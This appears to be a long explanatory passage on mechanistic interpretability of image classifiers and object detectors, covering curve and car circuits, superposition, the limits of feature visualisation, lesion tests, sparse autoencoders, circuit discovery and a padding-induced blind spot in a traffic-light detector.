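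Each curve unit gets most of its input from units for lines and smaller curves in earlier layers. The positive weights from a small-curve unit with a similar orientation form the shape of the larger curve, so the larger unit adds up evidence at every point along it. Small curves in the opposite orientation lower its activation. The pattern of weights rotates with the unit's preferred orientation, so one description covers all ten units.

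To test this description, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the units from scratch in *Curve Circuits*. A short program set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, using only the rules they had worked out. On drawn curves, the hand-written units gave approximately the same responses as InceptionV1's own curve units over a range of radii and orientations, but they handled colours and textures less well.

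The circuit has about 50,000 weights, and anyone who can write a working substitute for it must have understood its main steps. The weaker results on colours and textures show that the trained weights also do something that the rules leave out. Drawn curves are also an easy test, so an engineer cannot infer from a good match on them how many photographs InceptionV1 would classify correctly if the hand-written units replaced its own.

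Even for curves, single units may not be the best parts of the network to label. The ten curve-detecting units leave gaps between some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors in these gaps using sparse autoencoders, which extract features spread over several units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes both the original units and the new features as slices of one continuous representation of orientation.

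### Cars in dog units

In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well. The early layers were the easiest, with about 80 per cent covered. They contain units for edges, curves, circles and eyes, and *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* also reports units for very small heads. Later layers were harder to understand, and the car unit shows one reason why.

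The layer after mixed4c has no comparable unit for cars, and the network instead spreads the response to cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Another unit, in a later layer, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so it does not seem to respond to a feature that cats and cars share.

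Olah and colleagues think networks mix features this way because they have more features to represent than units to hold them. They call this superposition. For example, suppose unit A responds to long-haired dogs, unit B responds to short-haired dogs, and both respond to cars. A unit in the next layer can detect cars by computing A + B − 1, and another can detect long-haired dogs by computing A − B, with negative results set to 0 in both cases.

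| Image | A | B | Car unit | Long-haired dog unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Short-haired dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both dogs together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A third unit can detect short-haired dogs by computing B − A, so two units are enough to store three features. The arrangement fails only when both kinds of dog appear in the same place, which makes the car unit fire as if a car were there. If that rarely happens in the training images, the loss hardly rises, and the network needs one fewer unit.

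This happened as expected in very small networks whose features researchers had chosen. Olah describes how these networks stored more features as each feature became rarer, until they held five in two dimensions. Evidence from large networks is less direct, but in InceptionV1 the pure car unit comes before the mixed units, so the network can clearly separate cars from dogs before it combines them.

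An object detector may be less able to share units in this way. Most ImageNet photographs show one main thing, while COCO's researchers searched for photographs of dogs and cars together. A detector that stored both in the same units would have to separate them in the same image more often than a classifier would. *Zoom In* describes superposition only in a classifier.

Superposition makes weights much harder to read. A large weight from a dog unit to a later unit may pass on information about dogs, cars or both. If two connected units each respond to five things, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah considers superposition the main obstacle to this kind of research. He says that until researchers can untangle it, a network could always behave in ways they did not foresee. He also says superposition is more common in transformers than in image networks like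 InceptionV1.

### How far to trust the pictures

The reading of the car unit also depends on "window" and "wheel" being the right names for its inputs, and those names come partly from feature visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures this method produces can be completely wrong. They added a few units to InceptionV1 so that visualising a unit for feathers would produce a picture of a doughnut.

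The circuit relies on a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the artificial images produced during feature visualisation. Two units then subtract a large number, here 100, from the unwanted response.

doughnut path = doughnut unit − 100 × classifier

feather path = feather unit − 100 × (1 − classifier)

Negative results become 0, and the new unit adds the outputs of the two paths. For a photograph that activates the feather unit at 8, the doughnut path is 0 and the new unit outputs 8. During visualisation, the feather path is 0 and the new unit copies the doughnut unit, so the program draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and could also make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. With the whole layer's visualisations falsified, InceptionV1's first choice was right for 68.7 per cent of photographs, compared with 69.1 per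 cent before.

With another method, they made the pictures of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use such tricks to hide something from an inspector, but nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues studied.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for one class, and they ran pictures made for these units through the network. If a picture made for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the pictures scored close to 0, which means that a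 picture made for "cat" was about as unlike a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This test covered only units in the last layer, where pictures have to pass through the whole network. It did not cover the pictures of windows and wheels, which belong to units in the middle layers, or the pictures of curves.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a picture of what activates a unit most cannot, by itself, guarantee much about the unit's other responses. Suppose two units each have one input between 0 and 1. The first outputs the input itself. The second outputs 0 up to an input of 0.9 and then rises steadily to 1. Both have their highest output at 1 and their lowest at 0, but at 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0. If a unit's response were known to be a straight line, its two ends would be enough to work out the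 rest, but this is not true of neural networks in general.

The proof applies to someone who has only the pictures and the highest and lowest activations. Olah and colleagues also have the weights and the unit's responses to photographs, and Olah agrees that a picture is not decisive evidence. The two groups disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Zoom In* calls a picture plus example photographs "already quite a strong argument". Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining the two, but they would use pictures only to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and they warn that people can manipulate example photographs as well. The evidence for the curve units would be enough without any pictures, since it also includes drawn curves, rotated photographs and rebuilt weights. Nobody has published such tests of the names given to the window and wheel units, so the reading of the car unit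 is less secure.

More accurate networks are not easier to interpret in this way. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports extensive experiments in which people found single units no easier to interpret in larger image networks or in those trained on more images. Neither the architecture nor the training method helped. The experiments relied on the assumption that each unit represents one feature, so they may have missed features that are spread over several units. But they give no reason to expect that engineers will come to understand a detector by raising its AP.

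### Pictures that look more like photographs

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to make better pictures of what a feature responds to. Feature visualisation can produce images unlike anything in the world, and a search for the most activating photographs depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Moving the cut-off slightly can change many of the examples, which may make the feature appear to mean something else.

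Their method gives each natural-looking image a weight that grows smoothly with the activation.

weight = e^(strength × activation)

At a strength of 1, images with activations of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. There is no cutoff below which images are excluded. To produce such images, the researchers use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and steer each step towards a higher activation.

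They first compared the smooth weights with a cut-off in a simulation that used points on a plane instead of images. At the same average activation, the smooth weights stayed closer to the original distribution, at a distance of 0.31 versus 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slightly raising the required activation also changed the results less than half as much as it did with the cut-off. They then applied the method to DINOv3, a transformer that researchers also use as a backbone for detectors, and report that it worked well.

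A generator that has learned what photographs look like will put a road under a car, whether or not the feature responds to roads. People may find such a realistic picture easier to interpret and still mislabel the feature. HOGgles had the same problem. To check whether the feature responds to the road, researchers would have to remove it from the picture and measure the activation again.

### What an explanation of a box would need

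Even a complete account of InceptionV1's car unit would not explain how a detector places a box around a car. In 2014 Zhou and colleagues drew boxes with their scene network by outlining the area where a unit's activation exceeded a threshold. This locates an object roughly, but two cars parked side by side could form one area and get one box. The position of the box's sides also depends on the threshold, which a person chose.

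A detector uses separate weights to compute the sides of a box. An explanation of how YOLO26 does this would have to identify the channels that respond to, say, the left end of a car, and show how later weights turn their activations into a distance of 112 pixels from the grid point. The toy car unit contains no information about where a car's ends are. It outputs 2 for both short and long cars, as long as the windows and wheels are in the correct halves of its field.

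Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of their receptive field has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred. This contrast often occurs at the edge of an object whose background is out of focus. They found similar units in three other classifiers, including versions of VGG and ResNet, which have both been used as detector backbones. If a detector uses such units to place its boxes, sharpening or blurring the background should shift the edges of the boxes, and switching off the units should reduce that shift.

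The explanation would also have to cover the confidence score. In YOLO26's one-to-one head, some difference in the activations must determine which of several neighbouring candidates gets the high confidence, and finding a unit that only responds to cars would not identify that difference.

Attention adds another difficulty for YOLO26 and especially for RF-DETR. In a convolution, the weight between two positions is the same for every image, so an engineer can read it once. Attention calculates from each image how much one position affects another, so an engineer would also have to understand the weights behind that calculation.

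Reading YOLO26 from its weights would take far more work than reading the curve units, since even its small version has about 190 times as many weights as the curve units' circuit.

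## Attempts to find mechanisms automatically

Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten curve units in InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 units. Even at one month for every ten units, testing the rest as thoroughly would take a team more than 80 years. Detectors can be much larger, though their developers usually publish the number of weights, not the number of channels. The small YOLO26 has 9.5 million weights, and *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) lists the extra-large YOLOv8 at 68 million. Two neighbouring layers of 512 channels have 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs of channels whose weights someone might have to read, and retraining the detector changes those weights.

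Researchers have tried to automate much of the search for mechanisms. A program can damage parts of a trained network and record what it can no longer do, rewrite the network's activations as combinations of simpler features, or search for the units that matter for one task.

### Damaging a trained detector

In a lesion test, researchers switch off part of a trained network and measure what it can no longer do. They don't retrain it afterwards, as engineers do in a design ablation. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, did this to three transformer detectors trained on COCO: DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO. (This DINO is a detector and not the DINOv2 backbone in RF-DETR.)

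All three have an encoder, where positions in the image exchange information through attention, and a decoder, which turns queries into boxes. The decoder's queries attend to each other and to the encoder's output. A program set 5, 15, 30 or 50 per cent of the weights to zero at random, either in one of these kinds of attention or in the queries themselves. It repeated this 100 times at each level so that one unlucky choice would have little effect on the averages.

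Hütten and colleagues scored the class names with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. They scored the boxes with a variant of IoU.

generalised IoU = IoU − empty share of the smallest box that encloses both boxes

Suppose two 100 by 100 pixel boxes are side by side, 100 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0. The smallest box around both is 300 by 100 pixels and a third of it is empty, so their generalised IoU is −0.33. The generalised IoU falls further as the boxes move apart, while ordinary IoU stays at 0.

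The undamaged DETR scored 70.4 for its boxes and 85.2 for its class names, on 100-point scales. Setting half of the encoder's attention weights to zero lowered the box score by 39 points and the class-name score by 29. The same damage to the decoder's attention to the image lowered the box score by 26 points, and the class-name score fell only at this highest level of damage. Damage to the queries lowered the box score by 9 points and the class-name score by about 5. Damage to the attention among queries made little difference and slightly raised the class-name score.

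Hütten and colleagues had expected the encoder to matter least. DETR's developers had trained it without any encoder blocks and lost only 3.9 points of AP. The scores are different measures, but the contrast is large, probably because a network trained without a part can learn to do without it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupted their song at once, while birds with permanent damage to that region soon recovered. A design ablation, which removes a part before training, therefore can't reveal how much a finished detector relies on that part.

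The newer detectors withstood damage better. Deformable DETR, in which each position attends to only a few selected points, lost about half as much as DETR from damage to its encoder, and DINO lost little. When the program damaged 30 per cent of the attention weights in a single block, DINO's scores hardly changed, and Deformable DETR's only notable loss was 3.6 points for boxes, from damage to its last encoder block.

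Hütten and colleagues attribute DINO's resilience to a training rule that uses the error in one decoder block's boxes to also adjust the block before it. But DINO differs from the other two detectors in several ways, including how it forms its queries. Training a DINO without the rule and damaging it in the same way would test the explanation.

They did test another of their conclusions by retraining. When they removed the learned content of DINO's queries from the trained detector, its boxes were as good as before and its F1 rose by 1.15 points. They then trained DINO with this content fixed at zero from the start. F1 was 86.9, compared with 85.5 for a normally trained version, and the box score was 81.1 rather than 81.6. The lesion had revealed a part that engineers could leave out with little loss of accuracy, although nobody knew in detail what the rest of the detector was doing.

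Lesion tests locate a mechanism only roughly. They show that DETR needs its encoder's attention, but not what the encoder computes. A part that seems unnecessary may also have a substitute elsewhere in the network. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), later parts of a network can partly compensate.

Hütten and colleagues did not damage the convolutional backbone, and a brief literature search found no study in which researchers damaged a convolutional detector part by part. The closest experiments are by Dreyer and colleagues, who switched off channels for dogs and people in YOLOv6.

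### Splitting mixed units with sparse autoencoders

Lesion tests and hand-reading both work poorly when one unit responds to several unrelated things. To try to separate these things, researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of another network whose weights stay fixed. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a sum of learned directions, called features.

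activations ≈ constant + sum over features of (strength × direction)

Strengths are never negative. The autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has units, but training pushes it to use only a few of them at a time:

loss = squared reconstruction error + penalty × sum of strengths

In the earlier example of superposition, units A and B each responded to one kind of dog and to cars, so a car gives the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for each unit, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), can reproduce these activations only by using both features at strength 1, a total of 2. If it also has a feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can use that feature alone at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, but with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength, the loss is 0.14 instead of 0.20. Training therefore favours a separate feature for cars, although the loss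 formula has no term for cars.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1, using two to eight times as many features as units. Most positions in a photograph produce weak activations, so the program sampled positions with strong ones more often. Gorton then examined photographs across the whole range of each feature's activation strength. On Cammarata's drawn curves, some features matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations between those of the known units.

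The autoencoder also split some mixed units. One unit that responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, became a general boundary feature and a separate one for fur. Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the last was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew.

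Gorton chose these examples and does not present them as a systematic test. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into branches with filters of different sizes, and in each of two layers the autoencoders covered only one branch. Gorton had assumed that a feature would normally stay within a branch, but a later check showed that many probably spread across several, so these autoencoders must have missed some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and also found examples of features spread across layers.

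Other researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on several image networks. *SALVE* (2025) used a small ResNet and a transformer, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the transformers CLIP and DINOv2. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that classifies aircraft. Several features corresponded to recognisable aircraft parts. Sharma also suppressed selected features and measured how the class scores changed, which is better evidence than example images alone. But some features responded to several things, and they located the parts only roughly.

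Nandigramwar and colleagues applied the method to Grounding DINO, a transformer object detector. Their autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each candidate box and sets the rest to zero, instead of using the penalty. For each feature, they looked at the 64 COCO boxes where it was strongest. Some features seemed to stand for kinds of animal or for parts of objects, although the detector's training labels did not name those parts.

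One feature responded to hands and was often active when the detector predicted a knife or a mobile phone, even where the object was unclear or absent. Nandigramwar and colleagues infer that the detector may use the hand as a shortcut. Such a clue would interest engineers whose software had mistaken something in a student's hand for a gun. So far, the evidence shows only that the feature and the predictions occur together. Researchers could test whether the feature causes false knife detections by suppressing it and counting how many remain.

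*FFAM* (2024) applies a related method to detectors that work on three-dimensional scans. It approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers, and the resulting patterns typically correspond to parts such as wheels, car doors and roofs. A literature search found no sparse autoencoder trained on a YOLO detector or Faster R-CNN, though one may exist.

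### Searching for the car circuit

Even a clean feature is only one piece of a mechanism. Circuit discovery looks for the group of units and connections that carries out a task. Researchers first automated it in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes how the program ACDC works backwards from the output, tests each connection, and cuts those that hardly affect the result. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections in the language model GPT-2 Small for one task, and that people had already found all 68 by hand.

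*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding circuits in image networks. A person supplies a few dozen images of something, such as cars. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, the program computes an average score across the images.

score = size of the lower unit's activation × slope of the upper unit's response

Suppose a wheel unit has an activation of 3, and the car unit's response would rise by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in that activation. The wheel unit's score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A grass unit with an activation of 10 scores 0 if it has no effect on the car unit, and so does a unit with a large weight if it is inactive on these images. The program picks a fixed number of units in each layer, then sweeps up and down through the layers. At each layer it keeps the units with the strongest links to those it has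 picked in the adjacent layers, and it stops when the selection no longer changes.

Rajaram and colleagues gave the program 100 ImageNet photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and asked for five units per layer. It found the car unit that Olah and colleagues had studied, all three inputs they had named, and other units that respond to cars. This supports Olah and colleagues' reading of the circuit by hand, and a program can repeat the search for any object. But it returns a list of units and the strength of the links between them. The informative part of the hand-read circuit was the arrangement of windows above wheels. That arrangement is in the weights for each position, which someone still has to read.

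To test whether such circuits affect a network's decisions, the researchers retrained InceptionV1 on collages of two things, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas or a sports car and a loafer. The 20 classes were pairs drawn from ten kinds of thing. The researchers then blocked the circuit for one kind. With the sports-car circuit blocked, the network still recognised the loafer in a collage of a sports car and a loafer, but not the car. It divided its probability roughly equally among all the pairs that contained a loafer.

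Blocking the same number of units had a smaller effect when the most active units were chosen, and almost no effect when units were chosen by largest weight or at random. The size of a weight alone is therefore a poor guide to which units matter, at least in this network.

They also edited CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP can read, so written words easily fool it. For example, it may classify an apple with a paper label saying "iPod" as an iPod. Rajaram and colleagues tested it on pictures of red and green traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written over them. They ran the search on 50 images containing text and blocked the resulting circuit. This removed 6 per cent of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy on the misleading pictures from 3 to 87 per cent. They did not report how well the edited network handled ordinary pictures.

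*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) tested a similar edit on a transformer version of CLIP. Switching off 300 components, or 0.4 per cent of the total, raised accuracy on pictures with added text from 51 to 89 per cent and did not lower accuracy on pictures without it. The edit also raised accuracy on photographs of real written labels from 54 to 86 per cent.

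Researchers still disagree about how best to find the parts of CLIP that read text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) searches for attention heads to switch off, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that this search becomes less reliable in deeper networks.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a car unit takes the larger of two inputs, P and Q, and both respond to every car in a researcher's photographs. Keeping either input alone preserves the car unit's response, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return one with only P or one with only Q. These two circuits have no input in common, and neither shows that the car unit takes the larger of P and Q.

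*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites recent work arguing that several differently built circuits in a language model can each reproduce the model's behaviour on the same task.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Hu and colleagues point out that the features an autoencoder finds are not the only way to divide up a network's activity. The researcher chooses the penalty and the number of features, and different choices give different features. For example, the strength of Gorton's double-curve feature depended on the penalty. Stronger penalties gave the result Gorton expected, but that doesn't prove they were the right choice.

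Sheng and Fu studied how much such choices matter, using a transformer trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They trained ordinary versions and sparse versions, in which many of the weights were fixed at zero, then tested whether an ordinary and a sparse version used the same circuit. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared connections, but high when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads.

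Much of that overlap came from how the program broke ties. If 30 heads share the top score, a rule that always takes the ten lowest-numbered heads picks the same ten in both networks, and the circuits look identical. If the program instead picked ten at random in each network, the circuits would share only about three heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. They did not study image networks, but anyone who compares circuits in any network has to make similar choices.

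A circuit also depends on the example images used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that swapping a few photographs of crocodiles for others can change the "crocodile" circuit unpredictably. To fix this, they run the search 1,000 times, leaving out each photograph with a probability of 0.6 in each run, and keep a channel only if more than 95 per cent of the runs select it. They can then prove, with 99.9 per cent confidence, how many photographs someone could add, remove or replace without changing the decision about that channel.

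number of changes = log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.6) = 1.17, rounded down to 1

The guarantee at these settings covers a single changed photograph, though larger collections of examples allow stronger guarantees. The guarantee applies only to the search method in use, so a different method could still return a different circuit.

Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in the classifier ResNet-101 by switching off every channel outside the circuit being tested. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that classifiers are especially likely to mislabel, and OOD-CV contains images of objects in unusual conditions.

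| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits contained 34 per cent of the channels, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary ones. The certified circuit for crocodiles recognised them better than the whole network did, probably because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on that test. The results show that the certified circuits are small and sufficient to produce the right label, but testing them on other animals would show whether they can still tell a crocodile from a lizard.

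A stable circuit is also not necessarily a faithful one. In the circuit for digital watches, the search consistently selected channels that respond to watch faces and dials. It only sometimes selected other channels, many of which respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues treat these inconsistently selected channels as spurious and leave them out. But if ResNet-101 partly uses wrists to recognise watches, an account of how it does so should include them. The same procedure might remove the dog channels from YOLOv6's circuit for frisbees, which are the channels an engineer would most want to know about.

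Hu and colleagues answer the criticism more generally, arguing that researchers should look for what stays the same when the details change. They cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that still occupy the same larger space. For curves, this would mean that the autoencoders all show a group of units representing orientation, but differ in where one curve detector ends and the next begins. They also cite studies of language models in which the steps of a computation stayed fairly constant during training, although the components carrying them out changed.

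### What survives the criticism

The criticism largely leaves the lesion results for DETR unaffected, because they average over random damage and don't depend on finding the right circuit. Gorton's extra curve features also respond to drawn curves whether or not another autoencoder would divide the orientations differently. But the criticism undermines the claim that these features are the network's own basic parts.

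An engineer can also make CLIP much harder to fool with text without finding the only correct circuit. Two methods selected parts of CLIP in different ways, and blocking either selection had this effect. Similarly, Sheng and Fu found that their proof network's circuits for combined steps contained components absent from its circuits for single steps. Removing these components lowered accuracy on combined steps while largely preserving it on single steps.

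The evidence for the car circuit in InceptionV1 is weaker. Hand-reading and the automatic search both found that its units are connected and respond to cars, but neither shows that the network recognises cars only through these units. An engineer who missed another route could fail to predict the network's mistakes. For example, if they had found only input P, they would expect the car unit not to activate when something hid the part of the car that P responds to, but the unit would still activate as long as Q responded.

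## A traffic-light detector's blind spot is explained and repaired

Researchers have explained at least one mistake by an object detector by examining its internal workings, and used the explanation to repair it. A publicly available traffic-light detector found a small but visible light in one frame of a drive and missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly up or down the image. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to zeros that the software adds around the edges of feature maps.

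The detector is an SSD (Single Shot Detector), an older design. Like YOLO, it computes candidate boxes at fixed positions on its feature maps. Its backbone is MobileNet, a small CNN. The failure was surprising because a CNN applies the same filters at every position, so a light should produce much the same activations wherever it appears.

### Two likely suspects

An engineer who knew how SSD is built might first have suspected that its candidate boxes were too far apart to catch small lights. Müller and Dietmayer (2018), in *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection*, calculated that the boxes must start less than 2 pixels apart to guarantee an IoU of 0.5 with a light 5 pixels wide. In the later layers of their own SSD, the standard spacing was 8, 16 or 32 pixels, so a small light could easily fall between boxes.

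Another suspected cause was aliasing, which happens when a layer skips positions to make its output smaller. If a layer keeps every second number in the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, starting with the first, it keeps the 1. If the 1 moves one place to the right, the layer skips it. Alsallakh and colleagues acknowledge that aliasing can cause the same symptom.

Both faults should recur at regular intervals across the image, because the boxes and the skipped positions are evenly spaced, but the fault that Alsallakh and colleagues found appeared in only one band.

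### Lines on a blank image

They began with the 512-channel layer that SSD uses to find small objects. When they averaged the channels' feature maps over many road scenes, they saw straight lines that matched nothing in the photographs. The lines also appeared in the maps for individual scenes.

To separate the lines from the scenes, the researchers gave the detector an image made entirely of zeros, which should produce the same value at every position in a feature map. The first layer's average map was uniform. The second layer's was too, except for a border one position wide, which was darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. In later layers the border grew thicker and turned into several lines, which spread inwards from the eighth layer on.

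The border comes from padding. A 3×3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge of a map needs numbers from beyond the edge, so the software surrounds the map with zeros. In the first layer this made no difference, because the blank image was also all zeros. But each channel adds a learned constant to its sums, so the first layer's output was no longer zero.

For example, suppose a first-layer channel outputs 2 everywhere, and a filter in the next layer has nine weights of 0.1. In the middle of the map, the filter's sum is 9 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.8. Along an edge, three of the weights are multiplied by zeros, so the sum is 6 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. In a corner it is 0.8. Each later layer spreads the difference one position further in. When a layer halves the map, each position covers twice the distance in the photograph. After four halvings, one position spans 16 pixels, so a line three positions from the edge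 is about 48 pixels inside the photograph.

### From the lines to a missed light

At each of 45 × 80 positions, SSD computes a score for "background" and one for each kind of object. On the blank image, it correctly labelled every position as background. But in a band near the top, the background score was higher than elsewhere and the traffic-light score was much lower. The detector weights each feature map differently for each class, so the same lines could raise the background score and lower the traffic-light score.

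This suggested that the detector would miss lights in the band. Suppose a light adds 4 to a score that is −2 on an empty background. The sigmoid function converts the total of 2 to a confidence of 0.88. If the lines lower the starting score to −6.6, the same light raises it only to −2.6, which gives a confidence of 0.07.

Alsallakh and colleagues then looked for road scenes with a clearly visible light in the band. In one, the detector gave the light a score of 7 per cent, far too low to count as a detection. When they shifted the photograph up or down so that the light left the band, the score was high. They also placed a single light at many positions, one per image, and recorded each score. The detector missed the light at exactly the positions they had predicted from the blank image.

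They do not report how many of the detector's misses on its test images fell in the band, so while there is strong evidence that the blind spot exists, there is weaker evidence of how much it mattered in ordinary driving.

### Why 224 pixels is uneven

The border on the blank image differed from side to side, which zero padding alone doesn't explain. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the filters' average weights were lopsided, and attributed this to layers that use the padding on only one side.

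Suppose a map is 224 columns wide and the software adds one column of zeros on each side. This makes 226 columns, numbered 0 to 225, with zeros in columns 0 and 225. A filter three columns wide that moves two columns at a time starts at columns 0, 2, 4 and so on. Its last starting point is column 222, where it covers columns 222 to 224, because starting at column 224 would take it past the end of the map. The filter therefore uses the zeros on the left but never reaches those on the right.

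A map 225 columns wide has 227 columns after padding, numbered 0 to 226. The filter's last starting point is now column 224, where it covers columns 224 to 226 and reaches the zeros on the right. In general, such a layer uses both sides when

input width = 2 × output width − 1

so the input width must be odd. The same is true of height. Many classifiers have five layers of this kind, and the condition has to hold at each of them.

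| Layer | Input width, 224-pixel image | Input width, 225-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| First | 224 | 225 |
| Second | 112 | 113 |
| Third | 56 | 57 |
| Fourth | 28 | 29 |
| Fifth | 14 | 15 |
| Final map | 7 | 8 |

All five input widths are even in the first case and odd in the second. The widths that work for all five layers are one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 and 257. Researchers have trained ImageNet classifiers on 224-pixel images for years, mainly to keep their results comparable. During that training, the filters in these layers often cover zeros at the top and left but never at the bottom or right, and their weights adapt to this.

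Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on 225-pixel images. They added one row and one column of a constant value to each image, on randomly chosen sides, so the larger images contained no new information. The filters of the three ResNets they examined became much more symmetrical, and all five classifiers became more accurate.

| Classifier | Accuracy at 224 pixels | Accuracy at 225 pixels |
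|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

The gains of 0.3 to 0.6 points are small. Alsallakh and colleagues also report an accuracy of 76.15 per cent for another version of ResNet-50 with 224-pixel images and zero padding, and the two versions differ by more than ResNet-50 gained from the change. But if the change had no effect, the chance of all five classifiers improving would be only about one in 32.

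The extra pixel also enlarges the final map from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8 positions, which might help by itself. To rule this out, Alsallakh and colleagues retrained two of the networks on 226-pixel images and found no further improvement. This check is weak because a 226-pixel image also produces an 8 × 8 final map and gives uneven padding only in the first of the five layers. Padding 224-pixel images to 256 pixels would be a better check because it produces an 8 × 8 map with uneven padding at every layer.

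Better evidence comes from circular padding, which fills the border of a feature map with values from the opposite side. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on 224-pixel images to 70.28 per cent without enlarging any map. The gain was almost exactly the same as from the extra pixel.

### Repairing the detector

For the traffic-light detector, Alsallakh and colleagues used mirror padding, which copies the values next to the edge. If a row begins 5, 7, 9, zero padding makes it 0, 5, 7, 9 and mirror padding makes it 5, 5, 7, 9. Mirror padding keeps a uniform map uniform, so a blank image produces no lines.

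They first changed only the padding and kept the trained weights. The detector could then find lights in the former blind spot, which is the best evidence that the zeros in the padding caused the failure. The scores still rose and fell at regular intervals across the image because of the spacing of SSD's boxes, so the spacing, which had been suspected first, was a real but separate fault.

They then retrained the detector with mirror padding.

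| IoU needed for a correct box | AP, zero padding | AP, mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24 | 83.20 |
| 0.50 | 49.58 | 57.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.7 | 8.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The scores in the first row are high because they use an IoU threshold of 0.20, which two boxes of equal size can meet by sharing only a third of their area. At the more usual threshold of 0.50, the gain is 7.4 points, compared with 3.0 at 0.20. Part of the improvement probably comes from better-placed boxes, since the lines had also distorted the boxes' positions.

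The blind band may account for only some of the gain. With zero padding, a 3×3 filter uses a pixel in the middle of a map in nine sums and a corner pixel in only four. With mirror padding, it uses the corner pixel nine times too, and lights near the edges became easier to detect. Those near the right and bottom edges remained difficult, because the size of the image still made the padding uneven. Zero padding, however, can make training and use up to 50 per cent faster than the alternatives.

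None of this explains how the detector recognises a traffic light. Alsallakh and colleagues did not identify the channels that respond to a red lamp or its dark housing. They could spot a fault without doing so because they knew in advance what a correct feature map of a blank image looks like. This works for few other failures. For example, nobody knows what YOLOv6's activations for a frisbee should be when there is a dog in the picture.

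### What a sliding test would have found

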